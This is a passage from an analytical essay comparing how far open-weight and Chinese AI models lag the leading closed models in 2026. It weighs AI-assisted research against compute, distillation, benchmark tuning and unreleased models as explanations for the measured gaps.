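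| Lagging developer's points per year | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (no faster than before) | 22 points | 9.4 months |
| 21 (half as fast again) | 15 points | 6.4 months |
| 28 (twice as fast) | 8 points | 3.4 months |

In the middle row, the leader sped up more than the lagging developer, and the gap in points almost doubled, but the lag in months still got slightly shorter. So if the leaders have been accelerating, a shorter lag doesn't show that AI helps weaker teams more.

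### The latest figures

Most of the recent data compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, updated this estimate in May and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January.

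Those averages don't fit the formula well. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be a lag of almost seven months. Epoch AI likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The mismatch may arise because an open model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out, so averaging over release days would give a smaller figure than averaging over the whole period. Comparing each measure with its own earlier values is safer than converting one into the other.

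By September 1, the gap on Epoch AI's index had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The best open model trailed by 3 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Mozilla, which promotes open software, says the gap "resets every release cycle".

Mozilla also used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete half the time. It found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, but that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. I would not rely much on this projection, because the same trends imply a lag of about nine months a year earlier, whereas Epoch AI's index showed a lag of three months in October 2025.

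*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest series, which uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the tests behind the Intelligence Index change between versions. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a public closed model had scored as high.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 more days had passed. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier models were 71 days behind at release (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025) and 95 days (Kimi K3 in 2026), so lags at release show no clear trend.

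| Date | Index | Gap between open and closed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 points | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 8 points | 4 months |
| September 1, 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 5 points | Not reported |
| December 3, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 31 points | 93 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so its 93-day lag is also a rough estimate of how far China trails the United States. The true lag is shorter if a Chinese company has a better closed model. Epoch AI, in data that run to at least December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A three-month lag would be a record low, but it comes from a different index, and the same gap in capability equals fewer months when the leader is improving faster.

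Assessments from April 2026 conflicted. Epoch AI described the lag of open models as roughly constant, and quoted Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that it had fallen from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7%. But the 2.7% is a share of an Arena rating, so it can't be compared with a difference in percentage points.

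Older tests can also show a gap closing just as a new one opens. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on a different set of four benchmarks for each period. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 points on that period's tests, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning models three months earlier.

The newest figures fit a lag of three or four months better than a large change in either direction. A developer with a steady four-month lag is progressing as fast now as the leader was four months ago, so if the leaders sped up in 2026, the developers behind them must have sped up too. AI assistance could explain this, but so could copying and distillation, which pass on the leaders' progress regardless of how the leaders achieved it.

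### Anthropic's speed-up compared with everyone's

METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic alone and 1.4 times for all developers together. Applied to a pace of 14 points a year, these estimates differ by 7 points a year, about as much as the whole gap between open and closed models. However, the 1.4 isn't an estimate for Anthropic's competitors, because that data also includes Anthropic's models.

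Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, the others' scores overstate what their models can do, and the 1.4 figure may understate the real acceleration.

A pseudonymous blogger proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't, and the company fell behind. Its pace doubled in late 2025, and because it had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, it caught up and took the lead. Each company's pace doubled once, so the industry's best score isn't rising at four times its old rate. On this account, Anthropic's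 acceleration may just be the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, which OpenAI got earlier.

A similar speed-up has happened before. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Outsiders can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation based on METR's guess that AI help accounts for most of the current speed-up, because they can't check that guess. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but so did OpenAI's after 2024, so this doesn't rule out the explanation either.

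If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a developer that trailed on this index and then overtook the leader, and AI assistance may have contributed little to its rise.

Part of the acceleration may also be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump in scores with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the data quite well. A jump from a new class of model widens the gap once, whereas faster research keeps widening it until competitors speed up too.

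In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation for OpenAI's recent progress that doesn't depend on AI help. gw argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up the initial training of its models, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of stored-up research at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but argues that any explanation based on AI help has to explain the progress better.

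### What else moves the gap

Changes in relative compute could hide an effect of AI help. If AI help had narrowed the gap by 2 points while the leaders' growing advantage in chips widened it by 2, the measured gap would not have changed. In April, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had hardly changed. If that guess is right, the compute view predicts a steady lag. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have, according to 4o4-ai's summary of Lambert's predictions.

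Some cases fit the compute view badly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 86 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scores slightly higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size. Amazon, the largest cloud-computing company, has the best American open-weight model, Ergo. But Raschka found that on December 3 Ergo was 177 days behind the leader, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's model. Amazon may have put only a small part of its compute into Ergo, so this doesn't refute the compute view, but it does show that owning chips isn't enough to keep up with the leader.

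Outside estimates of the leaders' compute may be wrong too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each to train. That is at most 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The 10^26 figure covers only the final training runs, not the experiments that led to them.

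Distillation shortens the lag directly and links the lagging developer's pace to the leader's, because better models produce better outputs to train on.

Tuning models to public benchmarks can make the gap between developers look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. If lagging developers tune their models more each year, public benchmarks will show them catching up even if they aren't.

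The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lambert also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

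Finally, public series leave out models that developers haven't released. Anthropic's December data include three such models, from August, September and November. Seth Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that one of them scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The difference is about three months of progress at 29 points a year, the rate dprkay reads from METR's trend line.

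Counting that model would add about 7 points to Anthropic's lead, but it would not add three months to Moonshot's lag, because the lag depends on when Anthropic first had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for six weeks before releasing it, the true lag would be six weeks longer than Raschka's figure, unless Moonshot also had its model before release. If leading developers hold models back for longer, as Anthropic's pause on general releases implies, the gap between released models could shrink while the real gap grows.

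### Data that would separate the causes

Independent evaluators could account for tuning and unreleased models by running the same private tests on every developer's models and recording when each model was finished rather than when it was released. METR has had roughly the access needed for this at Anthropic, but evaluators would also need it at a lagging developer.

Researchers would need each developer's quarterly compute, divided between experiments, final training and agents, to separate the effect of AI help from that of compute. They could then compare developers whose compute grew at the same rate but whose researchers got strong agents at different times. Suppose two lagging developers both double their compute in a year, and one gets strong agents in January and the other in July. If the first gains 12 points by the end of June and the second gains 9, the 3 extra points are a rough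 estimate of the agents' effect. One pair would prove little, because a good idea or a failed training run could easily account for 3 points.

The effect of distillation is harder to separate from that of AI assistance, because a developer that buys access to a strong model can both use it for research and train on its outputs. To separate them, developers would have to disclose how much of their training data came from competitors' models. ByteDance could be a useful case, since it buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft and reportedly forbids its researchers to distil them. If its progress sped up more than that of Chinese competitors with similar compute and no such access, AI assistance would be a plausible cause, provided that the ban holds and ByteDance uses the models in its research as well as its products.
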